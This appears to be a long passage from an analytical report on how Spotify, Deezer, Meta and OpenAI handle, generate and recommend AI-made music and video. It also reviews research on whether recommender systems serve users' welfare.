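Spotify's second measure targets tracks instead of profiles. On 20 October it said it had removed more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules and kept another 50 million out of recommendations. Paul (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* that Spotify identifies the latter from listeners' behaviour and feedback, upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detectors. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop* that the company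 also changed its recommender several times in six months to favour human artists.

Neither number is a count of AI songs, because the tactics Spotify lists include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can make without AI. It is also unclear what period the 75 million covers. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) gives it as the total for the past year, but *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (TechSpot, 2026) had already reported the same number in July, for 2025 alone.

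Spotify says the tracks people skipped, ignored or complained about were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". This claim is partly circular, because skips and complaints are among the signals used to identify slop and spam.

Fraud is a better-supported motive. Spotify says in *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* that its total payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and that sums like these attract spammers. Under a revenue pool, a spammer who captured 1% of $10 billion would take $100 million, nearly all of it from other rights holders rather than Spotify. The filter therefore mainly protects Spotify's suppliers.

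### Covers and remixes

Spotify's largest generative product has yet to launch. In October 2025, Spotify said it would develop AI products with Universal, Sony, Warner, Merlin and Believe, according to eWeek's *Spotify and Major Labels Partner on Artist-First AI Music* (2025). The first to reach the licensing stage would let subscribers rework songs, for instance by turning a folk song into a dance track or making it sound as if another artist were singing.

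Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for the tool, on top of the ordinary subscription. Neither the launch date nor the price is final. Universal signed a licence covering recordings and songwriting in May 2026, and Merlin, Kobalt and Believe followed. At the end of October, Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner.

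Even when a label has signed, each artist decides whether to take part. Current stars have been harder to recruit than some veterans. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes the same choice for independent musicians, who receive royalties if they accept.

Under the proposal, royalties from a remix would go to the artists behind the original song. Spotify is also building a way to put remixes in playlists, and would credit their plays to the original on its charts. It is unclear from the reports who will own a remix, or whether Spotify's algorithms will recommend remixes to people who didn't make them.

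Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's two chief executives, says that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the streaming pool. Suppose 10,000 streams share a pool of $70, so an artist with 100 streams earns $0.70. If fans play remixes of the artist's songs 50 times instead of other people's music, the artist earns $1.05, everyone else loses a total of $0.35, and Spotify still pays $70. If the remixes only replace plays of the artist's own originals, nobody's earnings change.

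### One rule for outsiders, another for Spotify?

In *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion* (Kołodziej, 2026), the songwriter complains that Spotify fights artificial streams while inviting users to generate artificial songs at scale. Nobody now has to sneak AI onto the service, because Spotify wants to build it in. He also expects remixes to help older songs that are already popular, which would make it harder for listeners to discover working musicians.

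Spotify answers that artists choose to take part, receive credit and get paid. That sets its approach apart from uploading an unauthorised clone of a singer's voice, but it doesn't explain the treatment of an AI Persona that performs new songs and copies nobody. There, Spotify objects that listeners dislike finding out that an artist who seemed human is not, but the badge already identifies AI Personas. Spotify justifies the further step of excluding them by saying that its programming is meant to promote "authentic artists building careers in music".

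The table lists the two policies alongside what Spotify would save on each kind of track, assuming it pays for ordinary music from a revenue pool.

| Kind of track | Who receives the royalty | Direct saving for Spotify | Does a published rule exclude it from recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party AI track by an AI Persona | The uploader, at the standard rate | None | Yes, by default |
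| Other third-party AI track | The uploader, at the standard rate | None | Only if Spotify identifies it as slop or spam |
| Commissioned background track | The production company, at a reduced rate | Depends on the contracts | Not for being commissioned |
| Fan remix | The original artists | None reported | Not as an AI Persona |
| Track that Spotify generates itself | Perhaps nobody | Potentially the largest | Only if it falls under the rules above |

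Houghton notes that Spotify still pays ordinary royalties on legitimate streams of third-party AI music. Such a track is no cheaper for Spotify than a human one, so Spotify gives up no margin by excluding it. The policy is therefore weak evidence of what Spotify would do with AI music that did save it money.

The remixes don't save Spotify royalties either, but it could still have a reason to steer listeners toward them, because each recommended remix advertises the tool. To take invented numbers, suppose Spotify keeps $1.50 of the monthly charge and one in a thousand people who hear a recommended remix buys the tool for a year. Spotify would then earn an average of 1.8 cents per listener, more than twice what Aguiar and Waldfogel's figures imply that rights holders earn from a stream. The margin therefore need not come from cheaper content.

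The charge is partly right, because Spotify treats its own AI product more generously than outsiders' AI music in what it permits and sells, but so far not in what it recommends. The case would be much stronger if remixes started to appear in personalised playlists while equally popular, clearly labelled AI Personas did not.

### What may hold Spotify back

Spotify's public reasons concern listeners and spam. Surveys by Luminate, an entertainment data company, give some independent support for the first. Interest in AI music fell between May and November, though about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the fall was sharpest among the young.

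Deezer, a French streaming service, commissioned a larger survey of 9,000 people in eight countries from the polling company Ipsos. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 72% of streaming users want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. But 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, and only 41% would like to filter it out.

Attitudes like these would restrain a service most when people choose songs for the artist, and less on sleep or study playlists, where many listeners hardly care who is playing.

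The other restraints are plausible inferences. Spotify can hardly do without the major labels' catalogues, and the labels would have good reason to retaliate if it replaced their songs with its own. Söderström has said that Spotify doesn't need all the major labels to launch the remix tool, but that tool pays labels for every song it uses, whereas a catalogue of Spotify's own AI music would compete with all of them.

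Spotify's confidential contracts may limit what it can generate or promote, so outsiders cannot tell whether its restraint is voluntary or contractually required.

Copyright is another risk because music generators usually learn from existing recordings. According to Hypebot, Universal and Sony have sued the distributor DistroKid to reveal how much AI music is made with the generator Suno. A streaming service that trained a model on the labels' recordings without permission would be an easier target for a lawsuit, because it already holds their catalogues and owes them royalties. Licensing the recordings, as with the remix tool, avoids the lawsuit, but the service would again have to pay for each use.

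Artists can object even when a label agrees. NPR reports that in July 2026 the singer Lorde criticised a Spotify feature that writes AI descriptions of songs, and asked that artists be able to opt out. A catalogue of AI-generated music that competed with artists' own would presumably cause a worse dispute.

### Other services and Deezer's numbers

Houghton finds no large service that openly generates and recommends its own tracks. Apple Music and Amazon Music focus on what distributors must declare before delivery. Tidal uses detection software and pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks. Houghton's comparison leaves out Tencent Music, NetEase and ByteDance, so it does not show whether any Chinese service generates and recommends its own tracks.

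Deezer publishes the most data on AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. From January 2025 to August 2026, Deezer kept over 42 million such tracks out of recommendations. It also plans, before the end of 2026, to let users remove AI music from their search results.

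AI-generated uploads attract few listeners. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because bots played the songs to collect royalties. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8% of streams across the whole catalogue were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, only about 1.5 to 4.5 of every 1,000 streams come from real people playing AI music.

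Deezer attributes AI-generated music's low share of streams to its decision to exclude these tracks from recommendations, so the low share doesn't show that people don't want the music. A human musician whom the service never recommended would probably have few listeners too.

The counts depend on Deezer's detector, which looks for usually inaudible traces that generators leave in the sound. Deezer says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and flag at most 9 human ones. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it benefits if these figures look good. Still, they suggest that a service could enforce a rule about how music was made, instead of the rule Spotify chose, which is about who appears to have made it.

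### Can listeners tell the difference?

The best-known figure, that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, comes from a Deezer (2025) survey that included a short test with two AI songs and one human one. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

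The 97% failure rate is less dramatic than it sounds, because a person passed only by judging all three clips correctly. Someone who tossed a coin for each clip would pass 12.5% of the time, yet only 3% of people passed, which suggests that they leaned towards one answer. A listener who called each clip human with 80% probability, whatever it sounded like, would pass about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

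Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful experiment in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that people had made with Suno and shared on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates such tools. Each of the 308 listeners heard four pairs, two matched at random and two chosen because the songs sounded alike.

When listeners heard two songs and picked one as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time if the songs were similar, and 75% if the similar songs had lyrics. These rates exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Listeners who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, and many pointed to the vocals.

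Playlist listeners can't compare a track side by side with a similar song, and background music often has no vocals. Listeners therefore have the fewest clues where a service could most easily substitute generated tracks. The songs in the experiment date from February 2025 or earlier, and songs from newer generators may be harder to spot.

Data from real music libraries is consistent with this. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. The gap is large, although the figures cover different groups of people and one track in a library of thousands is easy to overlook.

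### Protection for musicians, or for listeners?

If people can't tell AI songs from human ones, and some add AI songs to their playlists, a ban on recommending them may serve musicians more than listeners. In the earlier formula, Spotify gives an AI Persona's songs a penalty so large that no predicted value to the listener can offset it. Much like self-preferencing, this biases recommendations by type of producer, but it favours outside suppliers.

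There is evidence of some demand for AI-generated music. According to DW, "Walk My Walk", credited to the AI act Breaking Rust, topped a US chart for country downloads in November 2025, although relatively few buyers are needed to top a download chart. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants generally preferred AI songs to closely related ones by independent artists. The experiment's researchers had selected the AI songs by hand, so the result is evidence about good AI music rather than the typical upload.

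People search for artists they already know and learn about new ones through recommendations. This weakens a reply Spotify could make, that verified human artists make up more than 99% of those its listeners actively search for. The exception for followers has the same weakness, since someone must find an AI Persona before following it.

A stronger defence is that enjoying a song without knowing its origin isn't the same as choosing it on reflection. Most people in Deezer's survey want to know whether music is AI-generated. Some would like a song less if they knew that no one had sung it, and a recommender that counted only their plays wouldn't detect this. Even so, a label would let each listener decide, and Spotify already has one. Spotify could recommend labelled songs only to people who have shown that they don't mind.

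Most listeners probably lose little under the present rule. They lose only the difference between the best AI song for them and the best human one, and popular genres have plenty of human songs. The loss is larger for listeners who want music that few musicians make, such as new songs in a minority language, because a good AI track might have no close substitute.

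## Meta and OpenAI: feeds of AI-generated video

Meta saves little by replacing posts on Facebook and Instagram with videos from its own AI models, because it pays nothing for most of those posts. A music service, by contrast, owes money for nearly every track it plays. Meta has still told investors that AI will add a huge new supply of content to its apps. OpenAI built a social app whose feed consisted entirely of AI-generated video, and closed it after less than seven months.

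### Vibes

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app. Users can generate a video from a text description, or change the look or music of a video from the feed, and then publish the result. The early version relied partly on models from two outside companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Meta said the feed would adapt to each viewer over time, but gave few details about how it ranks videos. In early 2026, Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app.

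Users could also post Vibes videos to Instagram and Facebook as Stories or Reels (Meta's short videos). The ordinary recommender could then show them to strangers.

Every Vibes video therefore starts with a person's request. A platform could also generate videos nobody requested and put them into people's feeds. Meta has tried this with still images. In September 2024 it announced a test in which Facebook and Instagram users would see pictures that Meta AI had made for them, based on their interests or current trends.

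| AI content in a Meta feed | Who asks for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Video made with an outside tool and posted on Instagram | A user | Exists |
| Vibes video | A user | Exists since September 2025 |
| Advertisement made with Meta's tools | An advertiser | Exists |
| Picture made for one user, unrequested | Nobody; Meta decides | Test announced in 2024 |
| Video made for one user, unrequested | Nobody; Meta decides | No launch announced on the earnings calls |

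Advertising is the most established use of Meta's own generators. By mid-2026, more than 9 million small businesses had used at least one of its AI tools for making ads, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta has a reason to show these ads because advertisers pay it to do so.

### What Zuckerberg told investors

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described AI content as the next stage of the feed since at least October 2024, when he said it would be "very exciting" for Facebook and Instagram. The quotation comes from 404 Media's *Zuckerberg: The AI Slop Will Continue Until Morale Improves*.

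A year later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he explained the idea through a three-part history of social media. Feeds first showed people posts from friends, family and accounts they followed, and then added videos from creators they didn't follow. AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content". He expected the recommender to become more valuable as the volume grew, because there would be more to search through to find the right item. His statement covers anything people make or remix with AI, including videos made with outside tools, and doesn't commit Meta to generating content that nobody requested.

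In July 2026 he went further, saying that Meta's new image and video models would open up a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" alongside posts from friends and creators. "Personalized" suggests material made for a particular viewer, but he was describing the future and didn't say who would ask for the material.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented both models on 7 July, but when Zuckerberg later listed what Meta had shipped in the past month, he named only the image model. Muse Video was still "coming soon" to creators, according to 界面's *Meta推出AI图像生成模型，接入聊天机器人和Instagram等社交应用* (2026), a Chinese news report.

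By the next call, on 21 October 2026, his attention had moved to Muse, a personal AI agent separate from Muse Video. Meta launched the agent in August, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). In an abridged Chinese translation of the call (东方财富网, 2026, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*), he discusses the agent's shopping commissions, its computing costs and several new models, but not Vibes or Muse Video. He may have mentioned them in passages the translation omits, but feeds of generated video were evidently not his main message.

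On that call, Meta said it had introduced "generative retrieval" on Facebook, where it now supplies about half of the traffic in Reels and has raised viewing time there by 1%. The system uses methods from language models to pick candidates from existing posts and, despite its name, doesn't generate videos.

### Why generate what others supply for free?

In the earlier formula, a streaming service's own track has an advantage because its margin is higher. On Instagram, a typical creator's post has the higher margin. Meta pays nothing for the post and keeps all the advertising revenue around it, whereas a generated video brings in the same revenue but uses computing power. If both appeal equally to a viewer, Meta earns more by showing the creator's post. Generating video is worthwhile for Meta only if it makes people watch longer or brings some other benefit.

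Public figures allow a rough estimate of how many viewings an AI-generated video needs to earn back its cost. Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $63.1 billion, from an average of 3.64 billion daily users, or about 19 cents per user per day. If a user spends an hour a day on Meta's apps, ten seconds of viewing brings in about 0.05 cents. OpenAI charged developers 10 cents per second for its standard Sora 2 video model when it opened access in October 2025, so a ten-second video cost $1. At that price, a video would need about 1,900 viewings.

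Even that is too generous, because most of those viewers would have watched something else. If the generated video holds each of them for two seconds longer than a creator's post would have, only those two seconds count, and the video needs nearly 10,000 viewings to cover its cost. Meta's own costs are surely below OpenAI's 2025 price, and they will fall. At a hundredth of that price, a video would still need almost 100 viewings if only the extra seconds count, which rules out making one for a single person. Vibes is much cheaper to run than a feed of videos made for each person, because one user's video entertains thousands of others.

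Showing an existing video again costs almost nothing, so Meta has no direct financial reason to recommend a Vibes video over a creator's, or the reverse. It could have an indirect reason to favor Vibes videos. Meta sells a subscription, Meta One, that includes extra AI features, and each recommended Vibes video advertises the tool that made it, much as remixes could on Spotify.

Meta would save little by ending its payments to creators. It has said that creators earned nearly $3 billion from Facebook's programmes in 2025, which is about 1.5% of its advertising revenue, then running at about $200 billion a year. A 2% increase in viewing would bring in more than that, if revenue rose in proportion. YouTube, by contrast, gives creators 45% of the advertising revenue allocated to their Shorts, its short videos, and 55% on longer ones, and it would save that share if a generated video replaced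 a creator's.

Supply and fit are therefore the likelier attractions for Meta. The company told investors in July that large language models now process every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram and describe its topic, tone and other features. Meta could combine these descriptions with a user's viewing history to instruct a video generator. It hasn't said it does this, but doing so would be a small technical step and would let it fill gaps where few creators post.

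However, Instagram already has an enormous supply of videos, and choosing better among them still brings large gains. One ranking change in the third quarter of 2026 raised viewing time on Instagram Reels by more than 4%, according to 东方财富网. Much of what people want to watch is also new. Nearly 45% of the Reels that Instagram recommended were less than a day old, and some of those must have been about things that had just happened. A generator can't supply real footage of a recent event, such as a goal from last night's match, although it can imitate it.

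The remaining benefit is that Meta would depend less on creators. Popular creators can take their audiences to TikTok or YouTube, and a feed that would survive their departure gives Meta a better outside option when it decides what to pay them. But advertisements made in partnership with creators were bringing Meta more than $15 billion a year by October 2026, so driving creators away would be expensive.

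Meta's image model shows how a platform can instead use creators' work to generate new images. *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* (Campbell, 2026) describes a tool that let users name an account and get pictures based on it. *Meta AI大战再落一子* (李, 2026) reports that the tool drew on public photographs and that account holders could opt out. Creators who opt out protect their own likeness, but the model can usually make something similar from other people's posts, much as with publishers and Google's AI answers.

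### OpenAI's Sora app

OpenAI released its Sora app in the US and Canada on 30 September 2025, five days after Meta launched Vibes. Users typed a prompt and received a video of about ten seconds with sound. They could also record their face and voice and let friends use their likeness in videos. OpenAI's model generated every video in the feed from a user's prompt.

OpenAI published principles for the feed at launch. Ranking would favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and videos from people a user knew over popular videos from strangers. Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they were in the mood for. Parents could switch off personalisation and limit endless scrolling for teenagers. The system would block unsafe material. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and would regularly ask users about their wellbeing.

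The ranking used more conventional signals, including views, likes, comments, remixes and, unless the user turned it off, ChatGPT history. A prediction that a video will inspire someone to make another is still a proxy. People may remix a video because it gave them an idea, or because a joke about a celebrity is easy to copy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added a stricter test. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora, and if OpenAI couldn't achieve that, it would discontinue the service. Few companies have publicly set themselves a standard so close to user welfare. (Meta has since offered some similar controls. Instagram users can now describe what they want to see on a page called "Your Algo".)

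The principles also worked against OpenAI's finances, in an unusually clear conflict between a platform's promise to users and its margin. Showing an existing video costs the company almost nothing, while generating a new one takes a lot of computing power. A recommender that turned viewers into creators therefore increased OpenAI's losses, and one that kept them scrolling would have been cheaper. Within days of the launch, Altman wrote that people were generating far more videos than expected, often for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would have to find a way to make money from video.

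Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, although new users needed an invitation. Appfigures, an app data company, estimated that monthly downloads then fell from more than 3 million in November 2025 to 1.2 million in January 2026. OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April. The Wall Street Journal reported that the number of users had peaked at around a million and fallen below 500,000, and that the app was costing about $1 million a day.

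On those figures, Sora cost between $1 and $2 per user per day. Meta's 19 cents of advertising revenue per user would have covered only a small part of that. OpenAI said it needed to focus, and that its video researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The closure suggests that many users lost interest and that the cost of generating video limits feeds of this kind. It isn't evidence that users regretted their time on the app, and OpenAI did not say that Sora had failed Altman's test.

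### How people respond to AI video

Meta reported in October 2025 that retention on Vibes was "looking good" and that people were generating over ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before the launch. Neither statement is much evidence about viewers. Meta didn't disclose how much media people generated before the launch, so the increase could still be small, and people are likely to make more videos after an app starts inviting them to. Meta gave no figures for time spent watching Vibes or for satisfaction with it. Time spent on Instagram has grown by double digits, but Meta attributes this largely to better recommendations and doesn't separate AI videos from others.

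More is known about third-party AI content. 404 Media describes how people trying to make money filled Facebook with AI-generated posts, which Meta's recommender spread to strangers because they increased engagement and time on the site. In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that about 21% of the first 500 Shorts it was shown were AI-generated. A new account has no viewing history, so this figure reflects YouTube's default recommendations rather than the viewer's past choices.

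Kapwing also found that 278 of 15,000 popular YouTube channels contained only low-quality AI video, and that these channels had 63 billion views in total. Such videos can therefore hold attention on a large scale, and some of that attention would otherwise have gone to other creators. How much is unknown, because nobody has compared the same viewers with and without AI videos in their feeds, the way Agarwal and Sen did for Google's AI Overviews.

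People speak less favourably of AI content than their viewing suggests. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of American adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Just over half were not confident that they could. In November 2025, TikTok responded to complaints by adding a setting that lets users see less AI-generated content, but most people never open it, so its use reveals little about the average viewer.

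A 2025 experiment by Møller, Romero, Jurgens and Aiello also found that activity can rise while perceived quality falls. They placed 680 Americans in small online discussion groups and gave some groups AI writing tools. Some of the tools made people take part more and write more, but participants found the discussions less authentic and lower in quality. The study is only indirect evidence about video, because it concerned text and people were talking to one another instead of watching.

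The evidence so far is consistent with two patterns: many people try AI video feeds as a novelty but fewer keep using them, and cheaply made AI videos draw a steady audience when a recommender shows them. The evidence doesn't establish whether viewers are better or worse off.

### Meta's labelling rule

On 2 December 2026 Meta began limiting recommendations of unlabelled realistic AI content. The rule covers images, video and audio that people could reasonably mistake for a real picture or recording, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*. Meta already required labels on realistic video and audio, and the update extended this requirement to photorealistic still images. Obviously stylised work and content with minimal AI edits are exempt.

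If Meta detects a post that should have a label and doesn't, it can remove the post from Instagram's Explore page, suggested Reels and recommendations in the main feed, though followers may still see it. Meta can also stop recommending any posts from accounts that break the rule several times. Creators may get a warning before they publish, can add the label themselves, and can ask for a review if they think Meta is wrong.

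Meta will recommend a labelled AI video like any other post, whereas Spotify leaves AI Personas out of recommendations even when they are declared as AI. Meta's rule therefore targets deception and does nothing to reduce the amount of AI content in the feed. A label could still reduce a creator's reach if viewers skip labelled videos more often, because the recommender would then predict less engagement and show those videos to fewer people.

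The published description mentions no exception for content made with Meta's own tools, so a user who posts a realistic Vibes video on Instagram presumably has to follow the same rule. But the rule will probably affect such videos less. Meta puts an invisible watermark on every image its model generates, as 李 reports, so it can recognise and label its own output without relying on the user. If it does the same for video, the posts that lose recommendations will come mostly from outside tools, whose output Meta has to detect by other means, and Meta admits that it can't label everything. This would give its own tools a small advantage, since creators who used them would be less likely to be penalised by accident.

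It is less clear how the rule would work for videos that Meta generated without being asked. The penalties apply to the posts and accounts of people who fail to disclose, but Meta would be publishing the videos, detecting any failure to disclose and judging any appeal. Viewers also couldn't tell from the words "AI content" whether a video came from Meta or from a stranger using a different tool, as is the case with the labels that EU law requires.

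## Testing whether a recommender serves its users

Meta can measure how long people watch AI-generated videos, but viewing time doesn't show whether they are glad they watched. Researchers have looked for better evidence by asking people about individual posts, and by changing people's feeds and surveying them afterwards. Most of this work studies social media feeds that don't include the platform's own content, so any conclusions about platforms steering users toward such content are partly inference.

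### Asking users about each tweet

In early 2023 Twitter, now X, offered one feed ranked by predicted engagement and another with the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

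The study left out advertisements and mixed the two sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, participants said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. A difference of 0.1 is small.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
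|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking tweets by engagement made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants valued the tweets this ranking selected only slightly more overall, and valued the political ones less.

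Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger and made people happier. It also had less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. What people say they want may therefore differ from what they would choose after more thought. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell much further without making the feed more one-sided.

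The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Rating twenty tweets is also tiring. The third feed drew on very few tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. The chronological feed wasn't a neutral baseline either, since it included some accounts that people followed because an algorithm recommended them.

To test for steering with the same method, a researcher could ask subscribers to rate songs from a playlist without telling them who supplied each song, then compare first-party and third-party songs from the same positions. This would resemble the outcome-based test of Spotify's New Music Friday but use listeners' ratings instead of commercial success, so a major label's advertising budget would matter less.

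### Why people can use a feed more and gain less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that has no conflict of interest. The platform tries to make users happy, but can observe only how much they consume. It has the same problem as a host whose guest has finished a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

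Each user has a reflective side, whose judgement counts as the user's welfare, and an impulsive side. Every item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. At first, items are worth v on average to the reflective side. After each one, there is a probability q that the user still wants more. Once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing, but the impulsive side keeps the user watching with probability p after each item. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness". On average,

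items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

Moreishness adds to the first quantity and subtracts from the second. The table takes v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
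| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows look the same to a platform that counts items viewed, but one user gains nothing from the visit and the other gains 10. If p rises any further in the fourth row, the visit is no longer worthwhile and the user stops coming, so the platform would see use climb steadily and then collapse.

Moreish content isn't always bad. If v also rose with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 at p = 1, the user's net value would peak at about 6.5 when p is 0.55. A platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of content it has, so it needs other evidence. The model assumes people correctly judge, before opening the app, whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who misjudges this could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

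Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with an enormous choice of content to a host who can bioengineer crisps so that guests eat as many as possible. The bioengineering is a metaphor for selection when a platform recommends from a catalogue, but a platform that generates content could actually design it to maximise consumption.

### Re-ranking real feeds

Two large field experiments have measured both use and well-being. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, which randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 users completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. Switching users of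 the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on well-being either.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings rather than the platforms' own options. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for some of the 9,386 participants. Two rankings promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those rankings also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fourth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

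Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. So a platform can sometimes change its ranking to benefit users or society without reducing the time users spend on it.

There was again no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the stereotype and news rankings. Those two rankings replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from accounts they didn't, which may have removed posts people valued. The experiment covered only desktop use, and it couldn't show how creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

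A change in ranking could make individual recommendations worse yet be too small to affect general well-being. Replacing a good piano track with a slightly duller one would hardly alter anyone's life satisfaction, so a null result on a life-satisfaction survey is weak evidence against steering. Measures more closely tied to the recommendation are more sensitive. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors, which found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a single list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) starts from a theory of what makes a job recommendation valuable and tests algorithms against it. A list may be full of jobs people won't get if it considers only their preferences, or jobs they don't want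 if it considers only their chances.

*Compass* (2026) lets people steer a feed by responding to short prompts as they scroll. About 49% of what its users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in a comparison group whose controls were outside the feed. Compass users also felt more in control and rated their time as better spent, though the latter difference could be due to chance. The prompts made no clear difference to how much unwanted content people saw.

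### What happens when there are more items to choose from

A generator can give a recommender far more candidates. Whether users gain from this depends on the errors in the score the recommender uses as a proxy for welfare, meaning an item's true value to the user. Suppose each item's score is its welfare plus an error, and that welfare and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution across items.

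With 10 items, the highest-scoring item then scores 2.18 on average. Half of that, 1.09, is welfare and half is error, because the two vary equally. With 1,000 items, the highest-scoring item averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is welfare. The score overstates the item's welfare by more as the number of items grows, but the user still gains from the larger choice.

Now suppose very large errors are more common, so that the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is above 38 half the time, while the highest welfare among 1,000 items is about 3.2. The item with the largest error therefore almost always ranks first, and because errors are independent of welfare, that item is about average for the user.

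| Items to choose from | Winner's welfare, normal errors | Winner's welfare, heavy-tailed errors | Welfare if the recommender made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.7 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 | 4.86 |

With heavy-tailed errors, users are better off with 10 items than with a million. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for items that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of welfare and have a sufficiently heavier tail than welfare does, the expected welfare of those items falls back to the average for all items as the threshold rises. If errors have a light enough tail and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare grows without limit.

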